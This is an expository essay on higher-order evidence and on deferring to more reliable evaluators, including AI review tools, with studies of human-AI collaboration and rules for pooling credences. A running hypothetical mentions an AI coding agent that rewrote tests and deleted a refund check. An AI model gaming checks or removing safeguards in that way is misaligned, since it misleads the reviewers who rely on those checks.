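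Lasonen-Aarnio still has to explain why the sentence sounds so bad. She says the volunteer's belief can match the evidence and still reveal a bad disposition. People who keep a belief despite apparently decisive evidence that they reasoned badly will often be ignoring reasons that really are decisive.

Sophie Horowitz, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, has a more serious objection. Suppose the volunteer solves 20 puzzles after drinking the coffee. Each time, she believes her answer while also believing that her evidence probably does not support it. Because she believes all 20 answers, she can count them all as right. A susceptible person would almost never get all 20 right, so she concludes that the drug did not affect her. This is plainly a bad way to find out. Anyone who says that she may believe each answer has to explain why she may not use those beliefs to assess herself.

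Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, agrees with Feldman that nobody can rationally accept the sentence, but he thinks the volunteer should reject its second half. He starts from what he calls the Akratic Principle, which says that it is never rational to hold an attitude while believing that rationality forbids that attitude in your situation.

Suppose the volunteer's situation requires her to believe T, which in Titelbaum's terms means that every fully rational set of attitudes she could have includes T. Suppose it also permits her to believe that rationality forbids believing T. Then at least one fully rational set includes that second belief, and it also includes T, because every such set does. But under the Akratic Principle, no rational set contains both. So if rationality requires her to believe T, it cannot permit her to believe that T is forbidden. Titelbaum defends a more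 general claim, the Fixed Point Thesis: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality."

The thesis applies to what a given body of evidence supports, which a person could in principle work out by thinking, and not to which evidence she has. Ruth could therefore be rational and still be wrong about which tests the agent rewrote, but not about how much a rewritten test matters given everything else she knows. Titelbaum concludes that when two peers disagree, the one who originally judged the evidence correctly should "stick to her guns". This is a version of the Right Reasons View.

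He also discusses a principle that supports the volunteer's confidence more directly, which is that a rational person is at least as confident of a claim as she is of anything that entails it. For example, it would be very odd to be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. The volunteer does not doubt the statements about bulls, and they entail T, so by this principle she should not doubt T either. Titelbaum allows that the principle might cover only entailments obvious enough for the person to see, but the one about Ferdinand is very simple.

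The argument above is weakest in its step from the Akratic Principle to the Right Reasons View. It starts from the assumption that rationality still requires the volunteer to believe T after she learns about the coffee, which Feldman can deny. On his view, her evidence now includes the news about the drug and no longer supports T, so she should doubt T and can correctly believe that she should. This is consistent with the Akratic Principle, which rules out accepting both halves of the sentence but does not determine which half to give up.

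Titelbaum runs into the same difficulty when he answers an example of Weatherson's. Frances correctly believes that people may lie to prevent a serious wrong. Brilliant Kantian professors then give her strong reasons to think that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe comes to her door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson says that Frances should lie and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that whatever gives her reason to believe her professors also gives her reason to do as they say. Either their testimony changes what it is rational for her to do, or the reasons for lying also count against their testimony. He notes that these two replies lead to opposite conclusions, and the Akratic Principle is compatible with both.

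Another way to save evidentialism is to distinguish what a person's evidence supports from what she can rationally believe on the basis of it. Munroe (2023) applies this distinction to sentences of the form "p, but my evidence doesn't support p". The volunteer's evidence might support such a sentence even though she could not rationally come to believe it. This would explain why the sentence sounds wrong, but it would not settle how confident she should be of her answer.

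### Matching confidence to reliability

One answer is Roger White's Calibration Rule, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a person draws a conclusion from some evidence, her credence in it should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself on that question beforehand. If immune people always solve the puzzle and susceptible people never do, the volunteer's credence should be 0.2. Aisha, the pilot at an altitude where only half of such calculations come out right, should have a credence of 0.5.

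According to the encyclopedia, the right measure of reliability must take account of base rates, meaning how common each answer is to begin with. Suppose a tired reviewer classifies 70% of safe changes and 70% of unsafe changes correctly, and 100 of every 1,000 changes are unsafe. She will flag 70 of the unsafe changes, but also 270 of the 900 safe ones. When she flags a change, the chance that it is unsafe is 70/340, or about 21%, although she is right 70% of the time overall.

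White's rule also has the drawback that Kelly saw in the Equal Weight View. Once a person has drawn a conclusion, the evidence has no further effect on what she should believe. In *Respecting all the evidence*, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz argue that a good principle must take both kinds of evidence into account. Under their principle, Evidential Calibration, the first-order evidence determines which answer a person should favour, and her expected reliability determines how strongly.

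The two principles give different results when someone has made a mistake. Suppose safe and unsafe changes are equally common, and Ruth learns that reviewers as tired as she is are right 70% of the time. She has concluded that a change is safe, but the log supports "unsafe". White's rule gives her a credence of 0.7 that the change is safe. Evidential Calibration gives her 0.3, because it requires her to be 70% confident of whatever the log supports. On this principle, she cannot make a misreading rational just by lowering her confidence in it.

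But Ruth is the person least able to tell that 0.3 is her figure under Evidential Calibration. She thinks the log favours "safe", so if she tries to follow the principle she will settle on 0.7, just as she would under White's rule. A colleague who read the log correctly and tried to follow the same principle would settle on 0.3. Like the Right Reasons View, Evidential Calibration gives Ruth no way to discover that she is the one who misread the log.

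### The best plan to follow and the best plan to make

Miriam Schoenfield's work helps explain why a principle can be a good standard but a poor guide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats judgements about rationality as plans, which people can assess by what happens if someone follows the plan perfectly, or by what happens if someone adopts it and carries it out as well as she actually can. If you need to leave home at 10:30 but usually run late, the best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to make may be to leave at 10:00.

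Schoenfield judges a plan for forming beliefs by how accurate the resulting beliefs are. In the drug case, we can measure error as the squared difference between a person's credence in her answer and the truth, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose again that immune people are always right and susceptible people are always wrong.

| Plan | Average error if everyone reasons correctly | Average error if 80% reason incorrectly |
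|---|---|---|
| Be certain of the answer that follows from the puzzle | 0 | 0.80 |
| Be 20% confident of the answer you reach | 0.64 | 0.16 |

People who follow the first plan perfectly make no errors. But if people adopt it after drinking the coffee, 80% of them will become certain of a wrong answer. The second plan wastes good reasoning, but it does much better for people who may not be reasoning well.

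An overseer who writes instructions for reviewers is looking for the best plan to make, meaning the instruction that will lead to the most accurate verdicts when these particular reviewers try to carry it out. No instruction would be better than "Be exactly as confident as the log warrants" if everyone followed it perfectly, but a reviewer who has misread the log will still think she is following it. If the company's records show that accuracy drops late in a shift, the overseer would do better to tell reviewers to pass on any payment change that arrives after their eighth hour, or to report no more confidence than the records for late reviews justify.

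Horowitz has raised two objections to treating plans of this kind as standards of rationality. First, "have a sandwich before reasoning" might be an excellent plan, but it hardly seems to be a principle of rational belief. Second, the best plan may differ from person to person, so Schoenfield's approach might not give a general defence of becoming less confident. Neither objection is a problem for an overseer, who can reasonably tell reviewers to eat before they reason and can give different instructions to reviewers with different weaknesses.

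An overseer can also decide some questions before anyone has reason to doubt their own judgement. Christensen imagines a scientist who knows on Sunday that a certain experimental result would strongly support a hypothesis. The scientist considers the possibility that on Monday he will get this result and also learn that someone has put a judgement-distorting drug in his coffee. On Sunday, he is confident that the hypothesis would be true in that case, because the drug would not affect the experiment. But if he does learn both things on Monday, he should not be confident, because he can no longer trust his judgement of what the result shows.

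Christensen considers whether the scientist could rely on his memory of what he thought on Sunday, but points out that the drug might distort memories too. A trustworthy written record would help more. If the company anticipated this kind of evidence and wrote a rule about rewritten tests, a tired reviewer can look up the answer, though she still has to recognise that the agent rewrote a test.

### Treating the evidence as an expert

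Another approach is to treat what the evidence supports as an expert's opinion. *Deference Done Right* includes evidential probabilities, the credences that a body of evidence supports, among the experts people might want to defer to. Ruth may not know exactly how strongly the log supports the claim that the change is safe, just as she may not know what a forecaster thinks about tomorrow. She can still ask how her credence should depend on the expert's.

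The best-known answer is the Reflection principle. It has the same form as Elga's equation for complete deference, under which a person who learns the expert's credence should adopt it.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why this fails for what they call a modest expert, one who is not certain that her own opinions are the ones to defer to. In their simplest example of deferring to such an expert, a person is evenly divided between two possibilities, and the expert has a credence of 0.9 or 0.8 in whichever one is true. Suppose Ruth's credence that the change is safe is 0.5. If it is safe, the evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that it is safe. If it is unsafe, the evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that it is unsafe, and so 0.2 that it is safe.

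Suppose Ruth learns that the evidence supports 0.9. Under Reflection, she should adopt 0.9. But the evidence supports 0.9 only if the change is safe, so she should be certain that it is. The two answers differ because a credence of 0.9 leaves a 10% chance that the change is unsafe, and therefore a 10% chance that the evidence supports 0.2 instead. When Ruth learns which figure is correct, she learns something the expert was unsure of. The same thing happens with any modest expert, so nobody can satisfy Reflection while leaving open the possibility that the expert is modest.

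Some philosophers, including Elga, repair the principle by telling people to adopt the credences the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. This version, New Reflection, gives the right answer in Ruth's case. An expert with a credence of 0.9 who learned that 0.9 was correct would become certain that the change was safe.

Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection is too permissive. An expert could have a credence in "safe" of 0.2 when the change is safe and 0.8 when it is not. If she learned that 0.2 was the correct figure, she would work out that the change was safe. Ruth could therefore regard her as an expert and still satisfy New Reflection. But if Ruth let the expert's actual credences decide, Ruth would reject the safe changes and merge the unsafe ones.

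Their own proposal is that to defer to an expert is to prefer, for every decision you might face, to decide by her credences instead of your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any number t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

For a yes-or-no claim, the estimates are credences. In the example, if Ruth learns only that the evidence supports a credence of at least 0.7 that the change is safe, she can infer that it is safe, so her credence rises to 1. If she learns only that the evidence supports a credence of at least 0.1, she learns nothing new, and her credence stays at 0.5. Both results satisfy the condition, which never requires her to match the expert's figure.

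We can check the claim about decisions by adding payoffs. Suppose merging a safe change earns the company $1,000 and merging an unsafe one costs it $3,000, so merging is worthwhile only if the credence that the change is safe is above 0.75. At 0.5, Ruth would not merge, and the company would earn nothing. If she lets the expert's credence decide, she merges when it is 0.9 and doesn't when it is 0.2. This earns $1,000 half the time and nothing the other half, or $500 on average.

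If an unsafe merge cost $19,000, merging would require a credence above 0.95. Neither Ruth nor the expert would merge, so she would lose nothing by deferring. She would lose nothing at any other stakes either, because the expert is closer to the truth than Ruth whether or not the change is safe. Ruth's squared error is 0.25 in either case, while the expert's is 0.01 if the change is safe and 0.04 if it is unsafe. Dorst and colleagues prove more generally that a person who totally trusts an expert must expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure.

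Total Trust also helps with the sentence about T, because it works in the other direction too. Given that the expert's credence in a claim is at most some number, yours should be no higher than that number. Suppose Ruth is 95% confident that the log supports a credence of at most 0.5 that the change is safe. Even if she would be certain of its safety in the remaining 5% of cases, her overall credence can be no higher than

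0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525

So if she totally trusts her evidence, she cannot be confident that the change is safe while being confident that her evidence doesn't support that conclusion. A smaller mismatch is still possible. In the earlier example, Ruth is 0.5 confident that the change is safe, but her average estimate of the figure the evidence supports is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Timothy Williamson which suggests that such mismatches can be reasonable. Chloe looks at an unmarked clock whose minute hand is at 20 past, though she cannot rule out 19 or 21. Suppose that, wherever the hand is, her evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in its true position and 0.2 in each adjacent minute. Her credence of 0.6 that the hand is at 20 is then exactly right. But she thinks there is a 40% chance that it is at 19 or 21, and in either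 case her evidence would support only 0.2 for 20. She can work out that her credence may be too high but cannot be too low. Her average estimate of the credence her evidence supports is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, yet she seems right to stay at 0.6.

Some philosophers deny that a rational person could be this unsure about her own evidence. Lasonen-Aarnio instead rejects every principle that makes what the evidence supports depend on a person's beliefs about that support, so she could also reject the limit of 0.525. But anyone who wants to defer to their evidence, in the sense of letting it determine their decisions, has to accept the limit.

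The volunteer cannot use Total Trust to decide what to think about Ferdinand. The principle is about probabilities, and the standard theory gives a probability of 1 to anything that logically follows from what is certain. Every candidate expert who is certain of the puzzle's two statements is therefore certain of T, whatever was in the coffee. The principle suits Ruth's uncertainty about what a log indicates better than the volunteer's uncertainty about her own logic. A friend who did not drink the coffee could help the volunteer more, because the friend has no reason to doubt her own solution to the puzzle.

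## Deferring to a more reliable evaluator, human or machine

The volunteer's friend is a better judge of the puzzle than she is, and Ruth could also face an evaluator more reliable than herself. Suppose her company installs an AI review tool, and its records show that the tool correctly classifies 90% of changes as safe or unsafe, while Ruth gets 70% right. The tool rates the new change unsafe, and Ruth thinks it is safe. She has to decide whether to give her own reading any weight.

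### Preemption and the track-record argument

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that it should not. On her view, known as preemption, an authority's judgement replaces your own reasons instead of being added to them. Ruth would still remember what she saw in the log, but she should not base her belief about the change on it. Constantin and Grundmann have also defended a form of preemption.

Zagzebski's main argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose you know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, but you still make up your own mind first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight where you differ. This will change your answer in some disagreements but not in others, and where it doesn't, you keep your own higher rate of error. Raz concludes that you can match the authority's accuracy only by letting its judgement replace yours every time.

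Ruth's figures illustrate the case for deferring to a more reliable evaluator. Of 1,000 changes, the tool judges about 900 correctly and Ruth about 700. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the tool must be right in about 200 more of their disagreements than Ruth is, however their mistakes overlap. If she always follows the tool, she is right about 900 times, compared with about 800 if she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements. Total Trust extends this preference for the tool's judgement to credences and to every decision she might face.

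### What a weaker evaluator can still add

The argument tells Ruth which answer to give, but not how confident to be. That depends on how often she agrees with the tool when it is wrong, which neither track record reveals. Here are two possibilities, assuming that safe and unsafe changes are equally common and that each evaluator is equally accurate about both:

| Over 1,000 changes | Ruth's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's | Ruth agrees equally often whether the tool is right or wrong |
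|---|---|---|
| Ruth agrees when the tool is right | 630 of 900 | 675 of 900 |
| Ruth agrees when the tool is wrong | 30 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Ruth's correct verdicts | 700 | 700 |
| Chance that the tool is right when they agree | 630/660, or 95% | 675/750, or 90% |
| Chance that the tool is right when they disagree | 270/340, or 79% | 225/250, or 90% |

If Ruth agrees with the tool as often when it is wrong as when it is right, her verdict adds no information to the tool's, and preemption gives the right credence. If her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, her verdict never overturns the tool's, but it changes how much anyone should rely on it. A release manager who needs 85% confidence to merge a payment change could act on the tool's approval alone, but should hold the change for another check on learning that Ruth objects.

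Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, connects deference with calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the things she calls 30% likely happen. Roussos also questions why a layperson's ignorant starting opinion should dilute an expert's report, since someone surprised by a hurricane forecast for London may know little about hurricanes. But others may still have something to add to a calibrated expert's judgement. A tool that reported 90% confidence in every verdict would be perfectly calibrated on these figures, and adding Ruth's independent reading would still improve on it.

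To be right more than 900 times, Ruth needs to identify disagreements in which she is likely to be right. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has suggested deferring except when you are certain that the authority is wrong. Defenders of deference reply that someone who can reliably spot an authority's mistakes on some questions is the better judge of those questions, so the other party was never an authority on them. This reply preserves preemption but limits it to fewer questions, because Ruth can be the weaker reviewer overall and still be more reliable on a recognisable group of changes.

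Suppose the tool reads only the current file, while Ruth has heard that the agent earlier deleted the refund check. If history of this kind matters in 60 of their 340 disagreements, and Ruth is right in 45 of those, she can overrule the tool in those 60 cases, follow it everywhere else, and be right 900 − 15 + 45 = 930 times. Whether she should instead overrule it whenever she feels certain depends on how often she is right in those cases. If she is right in only 40 out of 100, her total falls to 900 − 60 + 40 = 880.

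Even when Ruth has evidence the tool lacks, she may do better to give it to the tool and ask again, because the tool may still be better at weighing it. Similarly, an amateur detective who finds a clue the police have missed may think it points to one suspect, when an inspector who knows the whole case would see that it points to another.

### Adding an authority's verdict to one's own reasons

Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy reject preemption. They hold that an authority's verdict is a reason to weigh alongside your other reasons, even if it is often by far the strongest. This extends the idea behind Kelly's Total Evidence View from peers to experts.

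Both sides discuss a patient whose trusted doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey objects that if the doctor's verdict replaced everything the patient believed about the prescription, the patient would have no grounds left for recognising the prescription as absurd. Zagzebski answers that the patient can be surer that nobody should take so many pills than that this doctor is reliable, and can therefore stop treating the doctor as an authority. This gives the right result, but it lets the patient use their own beliefs about pills in deciding whether to defer, which is much of what her opponents wanted.

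Jäger also argues that people want to understand things as well as to be right about them. A junior reviewer who copies the tool's verdicts may become more accurate without learning why rewritten tests are dangerous. She therefore has a reason to keep studying the log, but not to merge a change the tool rejects.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, cites an accuracy-based model by Bokros in support of the view that one's own reasons still count. The model asks which policy would make a person's credences most accurate. If she is certain that the other evaluator is more accurate, she should adopt the other's credence. If she is not certain, she should mix the two:

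new credence = w × the other's credence + (1 − w) × her own credence

Here w is Ruth's probability that the other evaluator is more accurate. If Ruth is at 0.8, the tool is at 0.2 and w is 0.95, she should move to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23. If w is 0.5, she moves to 0.5, as on the Equal Weight View. Preemption is correct only when w is 1, and people can rarely be that sure of anyone, but with a well-established expert it gives nearly the same result as the formula. As with other forms of averaging, agreement never raises Ruth's confidence under this formula, so it suits disagreements better.

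### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange applies this debate to AI systems that outperform human experts. Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that such a system's output should replace the user's own reasons, and rejects it, arguing that the usual objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is a machine. Users who have seen a system succeed many times may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. The system also shows no hesitation that might alert them to a mistake. And if its output comes without reasons, users who let it replace their own have no reasons left to consider.

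On Lange's alternative, a user should defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable, but withhold or reconsider that deference in any of these circumstances:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a tested record.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

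Lange thinks this arrangement would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert to these exceptions. It would also give organisations a reason to keep humans in control that does not depend on moral or political values. Lange expects few current systems to qualify easily as authorities, but thinks some narrowly focused medical imaging systems come close.

Lange describes the system's output as one reason among others, but under the rule users should simply defer when none of the exceptions applies, just as they would under preemption. Ruth would then adopt the tool's 90% even when her independent disagreement should lower that to 79%. The rule also doesn't specify how far she should move when an exception does apply.

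### Checking the conditions without repeating the work

Deferring would save Ruth no work if she had to review the whole change again to decide whether to defer. She can check the tool's domain by reading how its developers tested it, including whether they tested it on payment software. She can also search the company's records for recurring errors, provided that someone has established the right answers for a sample of past changes. That takes work, but the company need not repeat it for every new change. A release manager can make both checks without opening the log, and can also see whether another evaluator disagrees if that evaluator has assessed the change too.

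It is harder to check whether the system failed to consider some evidence. Sometimes it is enough to know what went into the system. Ruth knows that the tool never received the story of the refund check, but she still has to look at this change to judge how much the story matters to it. And if the tool received an important line of the log but misjudged it, only someone who reads the log will notice.

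An easier test is to check whether a system's cited sources support its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tried this with 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and gave a final response. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that the system alone was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better on average by always following it.

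The citation check did carry information. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But the check also misled people:

| Situation | Physician found a supporting citation | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
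| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The numbers for wrong AI answers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign citations at random, so a doctor who already found an answer plausible may have been readier to see support for it. Still, this kind of check is least useful when a wrong answer comes with a convincing citation, which is when a user most needs the check. The wrong answer passes, and the doctor then has less reason to trust her own correct answer.

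In everyday use, it is hard to tell whether people who accept a machine's findings have checked them. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or stopped looking as hard. Some radiologists still rejected half of its findings while others accepted nearly all, so at least one of these groups must have been deferring too much or too little.

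When radiologists overrode the AI and diagnosed a clot it had not found, both the radiologists and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably mistaken, but a real clot can also clear with treatment, so the figure is not an error rate.

### How radiologists weigh an AI prediction

Someone who knows that an AI was not given all the evidence must still combine its verdict with her own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists did this with chest X-rays. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was given only the X-ray. The experimenters gave the radiologists the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists judged the same patients with and without the AI, in sessions at least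 two weeks apart.

Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's, closing about 18% of the average gap, but did not make them more accurate on average. This suggests that they did not successfully combine the predictions with the useful information that only they had.

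The average hides gains and losses. The AI's help improved the radiologists' estimates when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when it was uncertain. To explain this, the researchers fitted an altered version of Bayes' rule:

new odds = (Bayes factor of the AI's prediction)ᵇ × (radiologist's own odds)ᵈ

A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would calculate the Bayes factor after allowing for what she had already seen in the X-ray. In the model that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction far too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the prediction as evidence separate from their reading, although the experimenters had told them that both came from the same image.

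An invented case shows how the two errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI then gives 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, the AI's 30% looks like evidence for the condition, with a Bayes factor of about 3.9. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the AI's lower estimate based on the same shadow may well be a reason for her to go below 60%. If she treats it as new evidence and uses the weights from the study, she goes up to 67%.

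If she corrected only the weights and still ignored the overlap, she would go up to 85%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some of their mistakes worse. Agarwal and colleagues show that seeing the AI's prediction never makes someone do worse if they give it too little weight but otherwise reason correctly. Ignoring the overlap can make her adjust in the wrong direction, and they estimate this was a risk in 22.5% of the assessments.

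They then asked who should decide each case: the radiologist, the AI, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction. For one common finding, if missing it was serious enough, the best policy involved a radiologist in 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist did not see the AI's prediction. An overseer can apply this policy knowing only how confident the AI is. But the policy depends on the errors these radiologists made, and would change if training corrected those errors. The researchers also leave open whether their result extends to generative AI, which can explain its answers and respond to questions.

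### Whether a person with an AI beats the AI alone

Larger collections of experiments show a similar gap. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older, non-generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of the person or AI alone, whichever was better in each experiment. In the breakdown given by *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was the stronger of the two, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was stronger.

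Based on the track-record argument, we would expect this pattern if people override a stronger system too often, but the pattern was not uniform. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, and that teams tended to gain when creating content and lose when making decisions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers containing 1,955 results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison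 was exploratory and could reflect other differences between the studies.

Recent medical studies suggest that clinicians do better with an AI's help, but not clearly better than the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when it gave a second opinion, though the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the collaboration did not clearly beat the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare-disease care, the AI alone did much better than physicians using it. It fully succeeded in 21.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for unaided physicians.

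One recent result points the other way. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. On their own, people got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, making them more accurate than the model alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

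Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with an explanation but could not reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. The two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not account for the whole difference. But conversation plausibly helped, because someone who can ask questions can find out what the AI has overlooked. In the experiment with conversation, people who were better at inferring what the AI knew also worked better with it, though they were no better at solving problems alone.

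GPT-4o is well behind current systems, and a person would have less to add to an AI that answered nearly every question correctly. How much they could add would depend on whether they and the AI made the same mistakes. A study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and its partners compared more than 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people often knew the answer when the AI failed. The researchers simulated these groups from separate diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide how much weight to give a machine's diagnosis. A release manager can also combine separate verdicts if Ruth's is recorded before she sees the tool's.

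## Combining several verdicts without counting evidence twice

Suppose Ruth records a credence of 0.3 that a change is safe before she sees the AI tool's credence of 0.9. The release manager, who has not read the file, needs a single figure to compare with the company's threshold for merging. Pooling means combining several credences into one by a formula, and the right formula depends largely on how much evidence the evaluators share.

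### Three pooling formulas

For two credences p and q, whose odds are p/(1 − p) and q/(1 − q), the main candidates are:

arithmetic average: new credence = (p + q)/2

geometric average of odds: new odds = √(odds of p × odds of q)

Upco: new odds = odds of p × odds of q

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) named the formula Upco, short for the title of their paper, *Updating on the Credences of Others*, and traced it to an 1857 article by the logician George Boole. It combines credences p and q into the credence pq/(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

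| Rule | 0.9 and 0.3 (odds 9 and 3/7) | 0.8 and 0.8 (odds 4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Geometric average of odds | odds 1.96, or 0.66 | odds 4, or 0.80 |
| Upco | odds 3.86, or 0.79 | odds 16, or 0.94 |

Both kinds of average fall between the two credences, or match them if they are equal. Upco can produce a credence higher than both or lower than both, an effect that Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. Under Upco, a credence of 0.5 counts as no evidence, because its odds are 1 and multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

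All three rules treat the evaluators alike, so each is a way of giving their verdicts equal weight. All three also combine Ruth's 0.8 and Owen's 0.2 into 0.5. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that philosophers came to identify equal weight with arithmetic averaging because so many of their examples use credences that, like these, are symmetric around 0.5. The rules give different results when the credences are unequally far from 0.5, or when the evaluators agree.

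### Why two verdicts of 0.8 can mean 0.8 or 0.94

Suppose both reviewers start at even odds, read the same log correctly, and put the probability of safety at 0.8. The log multiplies the odds of safety by 4, and it does so only once, however many people read it. The combined probability should therefore be 0.8. Upco would give a higher figure because it counts the log twice.

Now suppose that Ruth has read only the code and Owen only the log, and that each started at even odds and reached 0.8. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe changes, 40 of the safe ones and 10 of the unsafe ones have code like this, and logs like Owen's appear at the same rates. If the code and the log are independent once we know whether a change is safe, 16 of those 40 safe changes and 1 of those 10 unsafe ones will also have a log like Owen's. The probability of safety is then 16/17, or about 0.94. Averaging would leave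 the manager at 0.8, as if only one reviewer had reported.

In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) describe a company whose heads of marketing, finance and operations each independently report a 97% chance of breaking even next year. They argue that the group should be more than 97% confident, since each executive probably relies on largely different information. But Upco would raise the group's confidence to about 99.997%, which is hard to believe because the three work for the same company and probably read the same accounts. On most panels, the members' evidence overlaps only partly.

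Reviewers can also share all their evidence and still make separate mistakes in reading it. In the earlier model of fallible readers, a second reader's agreement should raise the credence from 0.74 to 0.85. Averaging leaves it at 0.74, and Upco raises it too much, to 0.89.

The error grows with more readers. A third agreeing reader would take Upco to 0.96, although even certainty that the file is favourable would justify only 0.9. Easwaran and colleagues deal with cases like this by applying the rule to the question on which the readers' judgements are independent, which here is what kind of file it is. Two readers who are each 80% confident that it is favourable should together be 94% confident, which gives the correct 0.85 for safety. For the restaurant bill, one can apply Upco directly to the answers, because the bill fully determines each share and the diners make mistakes independently.

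### When multiplying odds adds someone else's evidence

*Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) identifies conditions under which Upco gives you the credence you would have reached by seeing the other person's evidence yourself. Your evidence and theirs must be independent given each hypothesis. The two of you must also agree on how probable their evidence is under each hypothesis, and the other person must have started out considering the hypotheses equally likely.

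If Owen's prior odds were 1, his present odds equal the Bayes factor of his evidence. Ruth can therefore multiply her odds by his to make the same adjustment she would have made on seeing that evidence, without needing to know what it was.

If Owen did not start at even odds but Ruth knows where he started, she can divide his starting point out:

new odds = Ruth's odds × Owen's odds / Owen's prior odds

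Suppose Owen distrusts AI-written code and starts at odds of 1/8 in its favor. He then reads a log that Ruth hasn't seen, which doubles his odds to 1/4. If Ruth multiplies her own odds by 1/4, she will treat an encouraging log as a bad sign. She should instead multiply them by 2, which is Owen's new odds divided by his old ones.

When Ruth does not know Owen's prior, Upco combines both his prior and his evidence with hers. Pettigrew and Weisberg think she may welcome this if his prior reflects some insight that she lacks. A prior can work like a few observations made in advance, and Upco adds Owen's observations to Ruth's. But if Owen's distrust is only a prejudice, she has no reason to include it.

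A manager must also avoid counting the reviewers' shared prior twice. If two reviewers begin with the same prior odds and gather separate evidence, the manager should multiply their final odds and divide by the prior odds. Suppose both know that nine in ten comparable changes prove safe, so they start at odds of 9, and they finish at credences of 0.8 and 0.2. The pooled odds are 4 × 1/4 ÷ 9 = 1/9, a credence of 0.1. Even the reviewer who finished at 0.8 found evidence against safety, since she started at 0.9. In the earlier case, the same two verdicts left the manager at 0.9 because neither reviewer had considered the base rate.

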